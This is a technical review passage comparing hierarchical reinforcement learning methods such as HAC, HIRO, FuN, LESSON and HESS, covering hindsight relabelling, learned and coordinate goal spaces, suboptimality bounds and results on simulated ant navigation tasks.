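Levy and colleagues explain the method with a two-level robot that must reach a yellow flag, with $H = 5$. The robot starts in state $s_0$, and its manager sets the goal $g_0$. The worker takes five actions, misses $g_0$, and ends in $s_1$. The manager sets four more goals, and the robot finishes at $s_5$, still short of the flag.

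A *hindsight action transition* replaces the goal the manager chose with the state the robot reached. Here the manager chose $g_0$ and the robot arrived at $s_1$, so the transition lists $s_1$ as both the goal and the state reached. The reward is −1 because $s_1$ is not the flag. A perfect worker would have produced the same transition if the manager had chosen $s_1$, so the transition stays valid however much the worker improves. It also removes the effect of the random noise that the worker adds to its actions to explore.

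A *hindsight goal transition* rewrites the target. In a copy of the manager's records, $s_5$ replaces the flag. The last decision, which took the robot from $s_4$ to $s_5$, now counts as a success and earns 0. The worker's records get the same treatment, with $s_1$ in place of $g_0$, so its fifth action becomes a success too. Four of the resulting records look like this:

| Level and kind of record | Starts in | Action | Goal | Reward |
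|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, hindsight action | $s_0$ | "go to $s_1$" | Flag | −1 |
| Manager, hindsight action and goal | $s_4$ | "go to $s_5$" | $s_5$ | 0 |
| Worker, original | State after four actions | Joint torques | $g_0$ | −1 |
| Worker, hindsight goal | State after four actions | Joint torques | $s_1$ | 0 |

The robot has missed every goal it attempted, but both levels now have at least one example of success. The manager also has examples of goals at about the right distance, since the worker reached each one in five actions.

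HAC requires the manager's reward to depend only on the final state and the goal. It cannot credit the manager with rewards collected on the way to $s_1$, because the route a perfect worker would have taken is unknown. This suits tasks such as reaching a flag, but it would suit Ant Gather poorly, because the score there depends on which apples and bombs the ant meets along its path. HIRO can handle both kinds of task because its manager adds up the task reward over the interval.

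When the worker misses a goal, HIRO and HAC relabel that goal differently before training the manager. Suppose the manager asks for a point 8 units east and the worker ends at (3, 1). HAC records the goal as (3, 1). HIRO includes (3, 1) among its candidates, but picks the one that makes the recorded actions most likely under the worker's current policy. HAC therefore trains the manager as if the worker could already reach its goals, which the worker may never learn to do. To keep the manager's goals within reach, HAC also tests some of them and penalises the manager when the worker misses.

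Nachum and colleagues wrote that HAC trained its levels together while "ignoring the non-stationarity problem". This seems inconsistent with a February 2018 version of the HAC paper, Levy, Platt and Saenko's *Hierarchical Actor-Critic*. In that version, managers already learned from goals that the level below had achieved and were penalized for some that it had missed.

### One, two and three levels

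Levy, Platt and Saenko (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight*, show why extra levels might help with a row of five squares. The agent starts on square 1 and must reach square 5. They assume that it always happens to move right. An ordinary agent learns backwards from the reward, one square per episode, and needs four episodes. A two-level agent, whose manager sets goals up to two squares away, needs two:

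1. In the first episode, the worker learns to get from square 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5, and the manager learns that square 5 is a good goal from square 3.
2. In the second, the worker fills in the missing moves, and the manager learns to ask for square 3 from square 1.

The levels learn at the same time. Results were similar over 50 runs on a row of nine squares, this time without the lucky assumption. An agent with two goal-setting levels above its worker came close to 100% success in three episodes, while an ordinary agent took eight.

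The final HAC paper extends the comparison to larger grid worlds and four simulated robotics tasks: balancing a pendulum, reaching with a UR5 robot arm, walking an ant to a point in an open field, and walking it through four rooms. In every task, the three-level agent outperformed the two-level agent, which outperformed the single-level agent. The single-level agents also used hindsight experience replay, so a lack of successful examples does not fully explain their worse performance.

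The original experiments also helped HAC by starting training episodes from all over the state space. *HAC Explore* (McClinton, Levy and Konidaris, 2021), co-written by a co-inventor of HAC, describes this as a "hand-crafted curriculum", since some episodes would start near the goal and the agent could learn those first. McClinton and colleagues instead started the ant in a small region at the centre of a field more than 300 times as large as the original. HAC, now with four levels, moved only a short way from the start. It also failed in a spiral maze that took over 1,000 actions to solve. Adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places solved both tasks. In a four-room task that needed little exploration, plain HAC learned slightly faster than the version with the bonus.

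Hindsight helps an agent learn from the places it reaches, but does little to help it reach new ones. If all of a manager's recorded experience ends near the start of the maze, nothing in that experience would lead it to set goals on the far side.

### Two-level HAC against HIRO

Levy and colleagues compared HIRO with a two-level version of HAC on the pendulum, robot arm and open-field ant tasks, and HAC had a much higher success rate on all three. They point to two differences. HIRO does not use hindsight experience replay at either level. It also evaluates goals by what the current worker does with them, so its manager may not learn much until the worker's behavior stabilizes. McClinton and colleagues are more cautious about the second explanation and say it may "partly explain" the result.

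The kind of reward probably matters as well. HIRO's own experiments rewarded the manager at every step based on its distance from the target, while HAC was designed for tasks where only success counts. *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021) compared a newer method with HIRO and found that HIRO learned very quickly in a simple maze with frequent task rewards. HIRO's performance fell severely when rewards were sparse, both in a task with a key and a chest and in a sparse version of the Ant Maze. In the simple maze, the newer method only matched HIRO, though it beat a hierarchy that used hindsight experience replay. That hierarchy was not HAC, so the maze result does not show that HIRO would beat HAC where rewards are frequent, but it does make it risky to generalise from three tasks that suit HAC.

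The two systems also explore differently. Except during its tests, each level of HAC picks a random action 20% of the time. For a manager, that action is a goal drawn from anywhere in its range. HIRO only adds noise to the goal its manager has chosen, and Watanabe and colleagues found that this made it revisit the same places.

The comparison between HIRO and HAC is little help in choosing between latent and raw-state goals, because both systems set goals in state coordinates. They differ in their rewards, relabelling, exploration and whether they express goals as offsets or fixed points. HAC outperformed HIRO, so training methods can make a large difference even when the kind of goal space stays the same.

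### What the designer still supplies

Both papers present their goals as general, but each system depends on choices that somebody made with the robot in mind.

HIRO's goals for the ant leave out velocities, and the manager's outputs have fixed ranges: up to 10 units either way in $x$ and $y$, 0.5 in height, 1 in the numbers for the torso's orientation, and whatever the robot's model file allows for the limbs. According to *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning*, the range in $x$ and $y$ roughly limits the straight-line distance between the ant and its target. This limit is generous, since an ant that took all 500 steps to walk the 48-unit route through the Ant Maze would cover about one unit per goal interval.

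The units matter too, because the reward combines the errors in all the coordinates into one distance. Suppose the manager sets a goal of moving by (10, 10), and all eight joints are half a radian (about 29°) away from the requested posture. The location error alone is 14.14, and including the joints raises it to only 14.21. Until the ant gets close, its reward depends almost entirely on location, so HIRO's broad positional goals work much like goals that specify only location. If position were measured in units ten times as large, the location error would shrink to 1.41, about the same as the posture error, and the same goal would reward posture just as much.

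The manager's outputs don't include positions for the movable blocks. In Ant Push, the manager therefore can't set a goal for the block's position. It has to find goal positions for the ant that lead the ant to push the block on the way.

It is harder to establish what HAC's managers chose as goals. The final paper formally defines every goal as a complete state, which for the ant means its joint positions and velocities. However, the February 2018 version includes a function that converts "an array from the state space to the goal space", which would be redundant if the two spaces were always identical. McClinton and colleagues allow the goal space to be "certain dimensions of the state space", and the task goals in their own ant experiments are regions of $x$ and $y$, although managers still choose whole states in their formal notation. The final paper's implementation notes list the network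 sizes and time limits but not the goal coordinates for each robot.

Most likely, "state space" was partly a notational convenience, and designers picked suitable coordinates for at least some of the robots. We can't confirm this from the text alone, so HAC's results are weak evidence that a manager can work with whole observations as goals.

Levy and colleagues state that they set HAC's thresholds for reaching goals by hand. A half-trained worker will almost never reach its manager's goals if a threshold is too tight, but it can stop well short and still receive full reward if the threshold is too loose. If each coordinate had its own threshold, a designer could set a very wide one for joint velocity, which would have nearly the same effect on the worker's reward as leaving velocity out of the goal. HIRO needs no thresholds because its reward varies smoothly with distance, but this also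 makes the reward depend heavily on the coordinates' units.

The most important thing a designer can supply is a position reading. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested HIRO, using its published code, on robots whose sensors imitated LIDAR, which measures the distance to surrounding objects. HIRO did poorly, and access to the robot's true location proved critical to its success. The paper groups HAC with HIRO and FuN as methods that need a goal space with some meaning for the task, and notes that many real robots have cameras or LIDAR but no reliable source of $x$ and $y$. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) set out to do without a position reading in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*. Their four-legged robot had to get through a 3D maze using its own camera and body sensors, without the global position or top-down view that earlier work had relied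 on.

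## Which kind of goal performed better in direct comparisons?

A direct test of two kinds of goal has to change only the goal space. Nachum and colleagues came closest to this in 2018, when they replaced HIRO's state coordinates with a learned goal space like FuN's. Success rates on their three navigation tasks had been between 66% and 99%, and all fell to zero. However, the robot's position was available in every task, and later experiments make the result harder to interpret.

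### The four ant tasks

All four of HIRO's tasks use the same simulated ant. In Ant Gather, the ant detects randomly placed apples and bombs through depth readings. An episode ends after 500 steps or when the ant falls over.

In Ant Push and Ant Fall, a manager that only sets goals closer to the target will fail. In Ant Push, the ant starts at (0, 0), the target is at (0, 19), and a block is at (0, 8). To get around the block, the ant first walks west to (−8, 0), which lowers the reward from −19 to about −20.6. In Ant Fall, the target is 27 units ahead, the chasm is 8 units wide, and the block is off to the right.

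### HIRO with feudal parts

The official code for FuN was not public at the time, so Nachum and colleagues built equivalents of three of its components into HIRO. They tested each one separately and then all three together:

- **Learned representation.** A network with two hidden layers turns the observation into a vector before either policy reads it. The manager sets its goals in this vector space, and the worker's reward depends on distances there.
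- **Transition policy gradient.** In place of HIRO's choice among ten candidates, this version relabels each stored goal with a random one close to the change that took place, with a standard deviation of 1 unit in $x$ and $y$. It imitates FuN's assumption that the worker moves roughly where the manager points.
- **Directional reward.** The worker's reward is a cosine similarity, as in FuN, and no longer a distance.

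They left out the dilated LSTM because the ant's observations are short lists of numbers that already describe the situation fully, so the manager has little need for memory. The results are averages over ten runs of 10 million steps each, using the best policy from each run:

| Version | Ant Gather (points) | Ant Maze (%) | Ant Push (%) | Ant Fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 ± 1.49 | 99 ± 1 | 92 ± 4 | 66 ± 7 |
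| With learned representation | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With transition policy gradient | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0 | 56 ± 39 | 1 ± 2 |
| With directional reward | 0.85 ± 1.17 | 16 ± 33 | 6 ± 17 | 7 ± 22 |
| With all three | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper labels the ± figures as standard errors, but some are too large to be standard errors. Ten success rates that average 56% cannot have a standard error above about 17 points. The figures are probably standard deviations, which show how much the runs differed. For example, 16 ± 33 would fit two runs with about 80% success and eight with none.

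Of the three single changes, the learned representation did the most damage, with the lowest or joint lowest score on every task. The other two were also very harmful, even though they kept HIRO's coordinates. The substitute for the transition policy gradient reduced Ant Maze from 99% to zero, so a zero on that task is not enough to show that a goal space is bad. The drop is odd, because HIRO did well on Ant Maze without relabelling. The substitute resembles HAC's hindsight actions but lacks HAC's penalty for missed goals, so the manager may have learned too little about goals that were too far away.

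Zero was also a common score on these tasks. Nachum and colleagues tested SNN4HRL, a hierarchy that chooses among skills it has practised beforehand, and VIME, an exploration method with no hierarchy. Neither exceeded 2% on any of the navigation tasks. Ant Gather is more informative because an agent can score points without solving the whole task. SNN4HRL averaged 1.92 points there and VIME 1.42, against 0.03 for HIRO with the learned representation. HIRO therefore did worse with latent goals than VIME did with no manager, which suggests that the latent goals interfered with learning.

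Absolute goals did much worse than directions in FuN's latent space, but much better than a directional reward in HIRO's fixed coordinates. The better form of goal therefore seems to depend on the space, a question FuN's own ablations left open. A distance is useful if the coordinates stay fixed, while a direction may work better in a space that stretches and shifts during training.

### Why did the learned goals fail?

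Nachum and colleagues attribute the difference to the worker's early training. Goals in state coordinates give the worker a useful reward from its first step, so it can learn to walk while the manager is still choosing goals almost at random.

A worker with latent goals also receives a reward after every step. But early in training, that reward measures progress through a space produced by an untrained network. The layout of that space is arbitrary and soon changes, so the worker has no stable goals to practise on. The manager, in turn, cannot learn which goals are good until the worker follows them with some consistency.

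This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. One test could freeze the network after some training and see whether the worker catches up. The description of the learned version also doesn't specify which training signal shaped the network. This matters because FuN's design depends on keeping the worker's gradients away from the manager.

The network received the ant's position as part of its input, so it could in principle have learned to copy $x$ and $y$ and ignore the rest. A good goal space was therefore available, but this kind of training did not find it, so the failure does not rule out good latent spaces. The same group later noted that manager–worker systems can do well on such tasks without hand-chosen coordinates, citing its own follow-up work, which trained the representation with an objective designed for the purpose.

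FuN was also built to learn from a screen and to use a long memory, and the ant tasks required neither. According to Hafner and colleagues, HIRO received body sensor readings, the robot's position, the target's position, randomly placed practice targets and a reward based on the true distance in the Ant Maze. A test on Atari screens would favor FuN just as heavily, because HIRO would have to use pixels as coordinates.

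### HIRO without a position reading

The test of HIRO in *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* comes close to a direct comparison. The paper's own method, HiPPO, needs no goal space because its manager chooses among six sub-policies. The task was a version of Ant Gather in which the ant observes 27 numbers about its body and 20 depth readings, which give the distance to the nearest apple and the nearest bomb in each of ten directions. HIRO did poorly until it also received the ant's true $x$ and $y$ coordinates.

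Without the ant's two position coordinates, HIRO's manager can still set a posture as a goal, but not a location. Both policies also lose the position as an input, so the test does not fully separate the effect of losing location goals from the effect of losing that input. The loss of location goals is the more likely cause, because the apples and bombs move every episode and the policies could learn little about where they are from the ant's coordinates.

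Episodes in this version could last 5,000 steps, ten times as long as in the HIRO experiments, so the scores are not comparable with HIRO's 3.02. But within the study, HIRO used raw observations as goals in both conditions and succeeded only when they included position. Its advantage over the feudal version therefore probably came less from using raw goals than from having two position coordinates in them, which happen to suit navigation. A robot without those coordinates gains little from using raw observations instead of a learned representation.

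### Did feudal networks beat their own baseline?

The poor results inside HIRO would be less surprising if FuN's goals had never helped much. Researchers disagree about whether they did. Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote that FuN could "dramatically outperform a strong baseline agent" on tasks that need memory or long-term planning. Hafner and colleagues, who built the later system Director, wrote that FuN "did not demonstrate clear benefits over an LSTM baseline".

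The second statement is too strong given the published scores. FuN beat the LSTM on five of the ten Atari games in the main comparison, tied on two and lost on three. It also beat the LSTM on *Montezuma's Revenge* and on all four memory tasks. FuN learned from stretches of 400 steps and the LSTM usually from stretches of 40. The shorter stretches did not handicap the LSTM, which performed significantly worse when Vezhnevets and colleagues trained it on stretches of 100 steps.

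Hafner and colleagues also raise a stronger objection: FuN's worker received the task reward, so it could learn to play without relying much on the manager's goals. Vezhnevets and colleagues don't state whether FuN still beat the LSTM when its worker learned from intrinsic reward alone. Limiting the manager to a one-step horizon also hurt FuN less than most other changes did. The evidence suggests that the architecture as a whole helped, but it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the goals. Hafner and colleagues avoided this problem in the standard version of Director by training the worker on goal rewards alone.

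Neither side's position settles the choice between latent goals and coordinates, since the LSTM had no goals of any kind.

### How much of the gain is exploration?

HIRO's developers investigated a similar question about its advantage over agents without a manager. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) separated two ways a manager might help. It might make learning easier, because a few decisions about where to go are simpler to evaluate than hundreds of joint torques. Or it might improve exploration, because an ant that walks towards random places sees more of the maze than one that moves its joints at random.

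Persistence alone has a large effect on exploration. An agent that takes 500 steps of length 1, each in a random direction, typically ends about 22 units from its start. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it typically ends about 71 units away.

The study used Ant Maze, Ant Push and two tasks in which the ant pushes a small block to a target. All the goals were changes in $x$ and $y$, which the team chose because they suit these tasks and remove the problem of learning a goal space. One experiment varied how long each goal lasted, separately for training and for exploration:

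- In training, an interval longer than one step was crucial on Ant Maze and Ant Push, but there was no clear benefit from making it longer still.
- During exploration, longer intervals tended to help on every task except Ant Maze. Even with a new goal at every step, HIRO often made some progress, unlike an agent without a hierarchy.

One experiment paired HIRO with a "shadow" agent, an ordinary single policy that controlled the joints directly and trained on a mixture of 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's. The shadow agent matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse on Ant Maze, provided that it learned from the sum of several steps' rewards at a time, with three steps working best. This result suggests that goals did not make learning much easier, since the shadow agent should otherwise have lagged behind even with good data. Without HIRO's data, an ordinary agent that used multi-step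 rewards made almost no progress.

Nachum and colleagues then tried to get the same exploration without a manager. In *Explore & Exploit*, one policy learns the task and another learns to reach random goals. Every few steps, the system picks one to control the ant, choosing the task policy 80% of the time. In *Switching Ensemble*, five policies all learn the task, and the system switches between them at random. Both methods performed about as well as HIRO, except that Explore & Exploit did worse on the harder block-pushing task and Switching Ensemble did worse on Ant Push. The team concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from exploration, and that the manager's goals did not make the policies easier to train.

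The study did not include latent goals, but it suggests another reason for their failure in the 2018 table. As soon as the ant can walk, random goals in $x$ and $y$ send it to different parts of the maze, whereas random goals in an untrained latent space might all leave it in the same corner, making small changes of posture. If HIRO succeeds mostly because of exploration, it would lose most of that success with a goal space that does not spread the ant around the maze, even if the space worked well in other respects. This would also fit HIRO's failure without a position reading, when the remaining goals concerned the ant's own body.

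Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusions to these tasks and designs. For example, they did not test whether a manager helps an agent transfer what it has learned to a new task. They found that giving the two levels separate networks improved HIRO's results, so exploration did not account for all of its performance.

### More recent runs

Researchers still use both systems as baselines, though rarely against each other. The feudal baseline in *HERAKLES*, which had done badly at collecting several pieces of wood in the game Crafter, was also weak over the full set of 17 goals. The overall score runs from 0 to 100 and gives extra weight to rare achievements:

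| System | Goals or actions chosen at the top level | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
| HERAKLES | Goals in words | 39.1 |
| BOSS | Skills in words | 27.6 |
| POAD | Elementary actions, with no hierarchy | 23.6 |
| FuN | Latent directions | 7.8 |

The three systems that scored above FuN all use a large language model. Even the one without a hierarchy scored three times as high as FuN, so much of the difference may come from the language model's pretraining. HERAKLES also used 200 hours on four newer graphics processors, compared with FuN's 20 hours on one older processor. These results are evidence that a small feudal network is no longer competitive in Crafter, but only weak evidence against latent goals, because none of the systems used coordinates as goals.

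HIRO also scored much lower in a later test than in its original paper. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, ran their own implementation of HIRO on Ant Push and Ant Fall for 10 million steps with five random seeds. It succeeded 0% of the time on Ant Push and 9.6% on Ant Fall, compared with 92% and 66% in the original paper. Their new method estimates the value of the goal the manager originally chose, which HIRO's relabelling can leave without a direct update. It reached 14.0% and 32.8%, still well below HIRO's original figures.

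Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the 2018 figures use the best policy found at any point in each run. A run that learned the task and then forgot it would still score well. Differences between implementations probably matter too, although the new implementation could learn a simpler reaching task with sparse rewards, where a version of HIRO without relabelling reached 76.0%. The tasks also vary between papers. HIRO originally trained with a distance reward at every step, whereas *S3* (2026), a study of how to keep a manager's goals stable, describes the Ant Maze as typically giving a reward only when the ant enters the target area.

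These results weaken the 2018 comparison more than any argument about its design does. On Ant Push, the learned representation appeared to lower the score by 92 percentage points. If Nachum and colleagues had started from a HIRO that performed like Liu and Jing's, both versions would have scored zero on that task, with no difference between the two kinds of goal.

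## What must a learned goal space preserve?

Learned goals had failed in HIRO, and later in 2018 Nachum and colleagues worked out what training a goal space should aim for. They argue that a good goal space lets the manager produce the effect of anything the worker could do. They proved an upper bound on the return an agent loses when its goal space falls short of this, and derived a training objective from the proof.

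### The loss from acting only through goals

If $f$ kept only the $x$ coordinate in the Ant Maze, the manager could not set a goal of walking north along the second stretch, even with more training.

To measure this kind of loss, Nachum and colleagues compare two policies that each make a decision every $c$ steps. One can choose any behaviour at all for those steps. The other can choose only a goal, which the worker turns into behaviour, so the goal works as an identifier for whatever the worker then does. If $V^*(s)$ is the best possible return from state $s$ for the unrestricted policy, and $V^*_{\text{goals}}(s)$ is the best possible return through goals, the loss is the largest gap over all states:

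$$\text{SubOpt} = \sup_s \big[V^*(s) - V^*_{\text{goals}}(s)\big].$$

This definition assumes a perfect manager and a worker that fully optimises its own reward. It therefore measures what a goal space can express and leaves out how hard it is to learn with that space.

Nobody can calculate the gap directly without solving the task, so Nachum and colleagues look for an upper limit. In the simplest case the manager sets a goal at every step ($c = 1$) and a behaviour is a single action. Let $\Psi(s, g)$ be the action the worker takes in state $s$ when its goal is $g$. The proof uses an *inverse goal model*, $\varphi(s, a)$, which works backwards from an action $a$ to a goal that should make the worker do something equivalent. Theorem 1 concerns how well this works in the worst case. If

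$$D_{\text{TV}}\Big(P(s' \mid s, a),\; P\big(s' \mid s, \Psi(s, \varphi(s, a))\big)\Big) \le \epsilon$$

for every state and action, then

$$\text{SubOpt} \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, R_{\max}\, \epsilon.$$

Here $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward the environment can give in one step. $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

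The worker does not have to choose the same action $a$ if another action has the same effect. For example, if two patterns of joint torques leave the ant in the same state, one goal can cover both. A goal space can therefore be much smaller than the action space without loss, if it merges only actions with the same effects.

### How tight is the bound?

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, every return lies between −100 and 100, so the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200. The multiplier in Theorem 1 is 19,800. With an error of $\epsilon = 0.01$, acting through goals reproduces the outcome of every action almost perfectly, but the bound is still 198, which excludes only the top 1% of the possible range.

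The bound is so loose because small errors add up over the agent's effective horizon, which is about 100 steps at this discount factor. In the worst case covered by the proof, the two policies diverge until they spend 99% of their discounted time in different states. Reducing the bound to 20 would require an error of about 0.001.

Theorem 3 covers longer goal intervals. The inverse goal model now takes in a whole behaviour of $c$ steps, and $\epsilon$ limits a weighted average of the errors after 1, 2 and so on up to $c$ steps:

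$$\text{SubOpt} \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma^c}\, R_{\max}\, \bar w\, \epsilon, \qquad \bar w = \sum_{k=1}^{c} \gamma^{k-1} w_k.$$

The weight $w_k$ is 1 for every step except the last, where it is $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $c = 10$, $\bar w$ is 100 and the multiplier is about 2,071, so an average error of 0.01 gives a bound of 20.7. The tenth step accounts for about 91% of the weight because the manager makes its next decision from wherever the ant is then.

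An error of 0.01 is a stricter requirement over ten steps than over one, so the nearly tenfold improvement in the bound may not hold in practice. If the worker's behaviour is off by 0.01 at each step and the errors simply add up, they reach 0.1 by the tenth step. The weighted average is then about 0.096, and the bound is 198 again. A longer interval helps only if the worker corrects its errors along the way and ends up roughly where it should.

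Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. In a simulator with no randomness, an ant that lands a millimetre from the intended spot has an error of 1, the same as an ant that went the wrong way. Ten steps of the ant's behaviour involve 80 torques, and a two-number goal is unlikely to reproduce the exact result of every combination. This applies to $x$ and $y$ as much as to a learned space, so the theorem cannot explain why $x$ and $y$ work well. It is mainly useful as a guide to what a network should learn.

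### Turning the bound into a training objective

The inverse goal model $\varphi$ and $f$ together predict where the agent will end up. Given a state and a behaviour, $\varphi$ outputs a point in the goal space, and states whose $f$ lies near that point count as likely outcomes. Nachum and colleagues prove that the bound holds if the KL divergence of these predictions from the true probabilities is at most $\epsilon^2/8$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that limit is 0.0000125.

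In practice, $f$ and $\varphi$ are two neural networks that train together on the replay buffer:

1. The system picks a stored state $s_t$ and the $c$ actions that followed it.
2. From these, $\varphi$ predicts a point in the goal space.
3. Training pulls $f(s_{t+k})$, the position of a state the agent actually reached $k$ steps later, towards the predicted point.
4. It pushes the positions of states $\tilde s$, drawn at random from the buffer, away from that point.

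The quantity to minimise is

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{c} \gamma^{k-1} w_k \Big[ D\big(f(s_{t+k}), \varphi\big) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s}\, e^{-D(f(\tilde s),\, \varphi)} \Big],$$

where $\varphi$ stands for the predicted point. This is a *contrastive* objective, since it contrasts real outcomes with random states. Without the second term, the network could map every state to a single point and make perfect predictions. With it, such a collapse gives a bracket of exactly 0. If the real outcome is 0.5 from the predicted point and the random states are all 5 away, the bracket is 0.5 − 5 = −4.5, which is much better.

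The proof also leads to a slightly different worker reward, which adds two correction terms to the usual $-D(f(s'), g)$. With these terms, the worker aims for a spread of outcomes around the goal instead of just getting as close as it can. The system estimates both terms with its existing networks.

The guarantee weakens further in practice, because the theorem requires a small error in every state and for every behaviour, whereas training lowers the average error over the data in the buffer. Parts of the maze that the ant has never visited have no influence on $f$.

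### The learned space against $x$ and $y$

Nachum and colleagues tested the objective on six tasks: Ant Maze, Ant Push, Ant Fall, a maze for a simple moving point, and two tasks in which the ant pushes a small block to a target. Every learned goal had two dimensions. They trained each system for 10 million steps and plotted the median of ten runs.

| Goal space | Where it comes from | Outcome on the ant tasks |
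|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ (the "oracle") | A person picks the coordinates | The standard for comparison |
| Contrastive | The objective above | Close to the oracle |
| End-to-end | Gradients from the manager's own reinforcement learning | Mostly no progress |
| Autoencoder | A network compresses the observation and learns to rebuild it | Mostly no progress |
| Whole observation | No learning or selection | Mostly no progress |

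The end-to-end goals still failed here, even though their training signal is clear, which it was not in the earlier HIRO experiment. According to Nachum and colleagues, end-to-end training leaves the goal space under-defined, so some useful sub-tasks have no goal.

The autoencoder, by contrast, is trained to reconstruct everything in the observation, including joint velocities that vary widely but matter little for navigation. It must compress all this into two numbers, and its training objective does little to make them represent position. It did well only in the maze with the moving point, where the observation contains little besides position.

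In another set of runs, Nachum and colleagues replaced $x$ and $y$ in the observation with a 5 × 5-pixel top-down image of the surroundings, in which each pixel covered an area as wide as the corridor. The contrastive objective still produced a space laid out much like the maze, and the system again performed close to the oracle. HIRO's original goals had matched the oracle on the tasks without images but did much worse here, because the coordinates they used were no longer useful.

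The learned space resembled $x$ and $y$ even when the training data came from a manager that chose goals at random, so the method does not need a good initial policy. When Nachum and colleagues froze a space learned on the Ant Maze and reused it in a reflected maze and on Ant Push, new policies learned both tasks well. On one of the block tasks, the space responded more to the block's position than to the ant's, which suits a task that rewards moving the block.

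### Good coordinates need not be raw

These results strengthen the case that HIRO's early advantage came from well-chosen coordinates rather than from the use of raw state. Goals based on position alone worked best, and those using the whole observation mostly failed. Goals in a latent space came close to matching position goals, even though the space didn't directly copy any coordinate.

*Hierarchical Policy Learning is Sensitive to Goal Space Design* (Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues, 2019) supports this reading with a controlled test, which altered the goals of a robot arm that were originally $x$, $y$ and $z$ positions. Rotating the axes by 45°, so that two of the coordinates became mixtures of the originals, did not harm hierarchical actor-critic, and small amounts of random noise made almost no difference. But with a fourth coordinate that was always zero, the system had not converged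 after 100 epochs (rounds of training), whereas without it the system converged in 10.

The extra coordinate neither added nor removed information. It also had no effect on an agent without a manager, so Dwiel and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lay in choosing goals. The goal range and tolerance they used may explain this difficulty. The manager could set each coordinate between −0.1 and 0.1, and the worker succeeded if it came within 0.1 of the goal. If the manager sets the extra coordinate to 0.08, the worker cannot reduce that part of the error and has a tolerance of only 0.06 left for the other three. HAC's penalty for missed goals and its hindsight actions were not enough to fix the problem.

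HIRO's goals include coordinates besides position, but the ant can change all of them. If the goal sets one of these to an unreachable value, the worker's reward is lower, but the worker can still raise it by bringing the other coordinates closer to their targets.

A goal space has to leave out some information without losing what the worker needs. Many recent systems keep whatever helps predict value, which is roughly how far the agent is from its goal. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park et al., 2026) shows that this can discard information the worker needs to choose an action. For example, if an agent on a line of whole numbers can move one step left or right and is at 5, the goals 4 and 6 are both one step away and have the same value. A goal space that records only the distance $|s - g|$ between state and goal predicts value perfectly, but it gives the worker the same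 input for both goals even though one requires a step left and the other a step right. The signed difference $s - g$ solves this problem because it also records the direction.

Hyeon and colleagues call their condition *action sufficiency*. A goal's description meets it if someone who knows the state and the description would learn nothing more about the best action from seeing the full goal. If a description fails this test, no amount of data or training can fully make up for it. They tested for this failure in HIQL, a manager–worker system that learns from a fixed dataset and describes its goals by features useful for predicting value. On a set of cube-moving tasks, they replaced the manager with perfect short-term goals. The worker still succeeded much less often than a worker whose goal description had trained together with its own policy. HIQL's value estimates rose fairly consistently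 along the best route to the target, so they were not the cause.

Action sufficiency and Nachum and colleagues' condition both depend on how the worker's actions must differ between goals. The whole observation satisfies action sufficiency because it drops nothing, yet it did badly as a goal space on the ant tasks. Both conditions describe what a goal space must keep, but a manager also needs a space small enough to search.

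### Slow features

Even a goal space that works well after training can cause problems while it is being learned, because each update of $f$ can change what a given goal vector means.

One approach is to look for features that change slowly as the ant moves, since the manager also acts slowly. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics*, built a system called LESSON on this idea. Its network minimises

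$$\lVert f(s_t) - f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2 + \max\big(0,\; m - \lVert f(s_t) - f(s_{t+c}) \rVert^2\big).$$

The first term of the loss keeps consecutive states close together, and the second pushes apart states separated by $c$ steps until the distance between them reaches the margin $m$. Suppose $m = 1$, $c = 10$, and the ant walks steadily at 0.1 units per step while one leg swings by 0.5 per step and returns to its starting angle after ten steps. Using the ant's position as the feature gives a loss of 0.01 + 0 = 0.01. Using the leg angle gives 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and a constant feature gives 1. Position therefore gives by far the lowest loss, although nothing in the loss specifies position as the feature to learn.

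Li and colleagues also proved that if a goal space can have only a few dimensions, choosing the slowest features gives the best exploration. The ant's legs swing through most of their range without direction, but the ant will cross the maze only if directed to. The proof assumes a manager that sets random goals, a perfect worker and features that vary independently. The last assumption is false for an ant, which can change its position only by moving its legs. LESSON, which learns slow features, still reached 100% success on the Ant Maze after 1.5 million steps, less than half as many as Nachum and colleagues' contrastive method needed. On Ant Push, its learned space closely resembled the ant's $x$ and $y$ coordinates.

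A feature that changes slowly within an episode can still change quickly over the course of training. LESSON updates its network at every step, and nothing in its objective prevents the whole space from rotating or stretching between updates. *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces HESS, a follow-up to LESSON that stabilizes part of the space. Before each update, HESS ranks the stored examples by how well they already satisfy LESSON's objective. It then adds a penalty for moving $f(s)$ away from its old value for the best 30%, while the rest can move freely. This keeps the representations of familiar parts of the maze in place while the network learns to represent new ones.

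Pictures of the latent space learned on an Ant Maze with image input show that it shifted during training without the penalty. To send the ant the same way from the start of the maze, the manager had to set a goal upwards in the latent space after 250,000 steps and to the right after 650,000. With the penalty, the area around the start hardly moved after the first 250,000 steps. Removing the penalty hurt performance most on tasks with image input. When the input was a list of coordinates and joint readings, the network generalised well enough without it.

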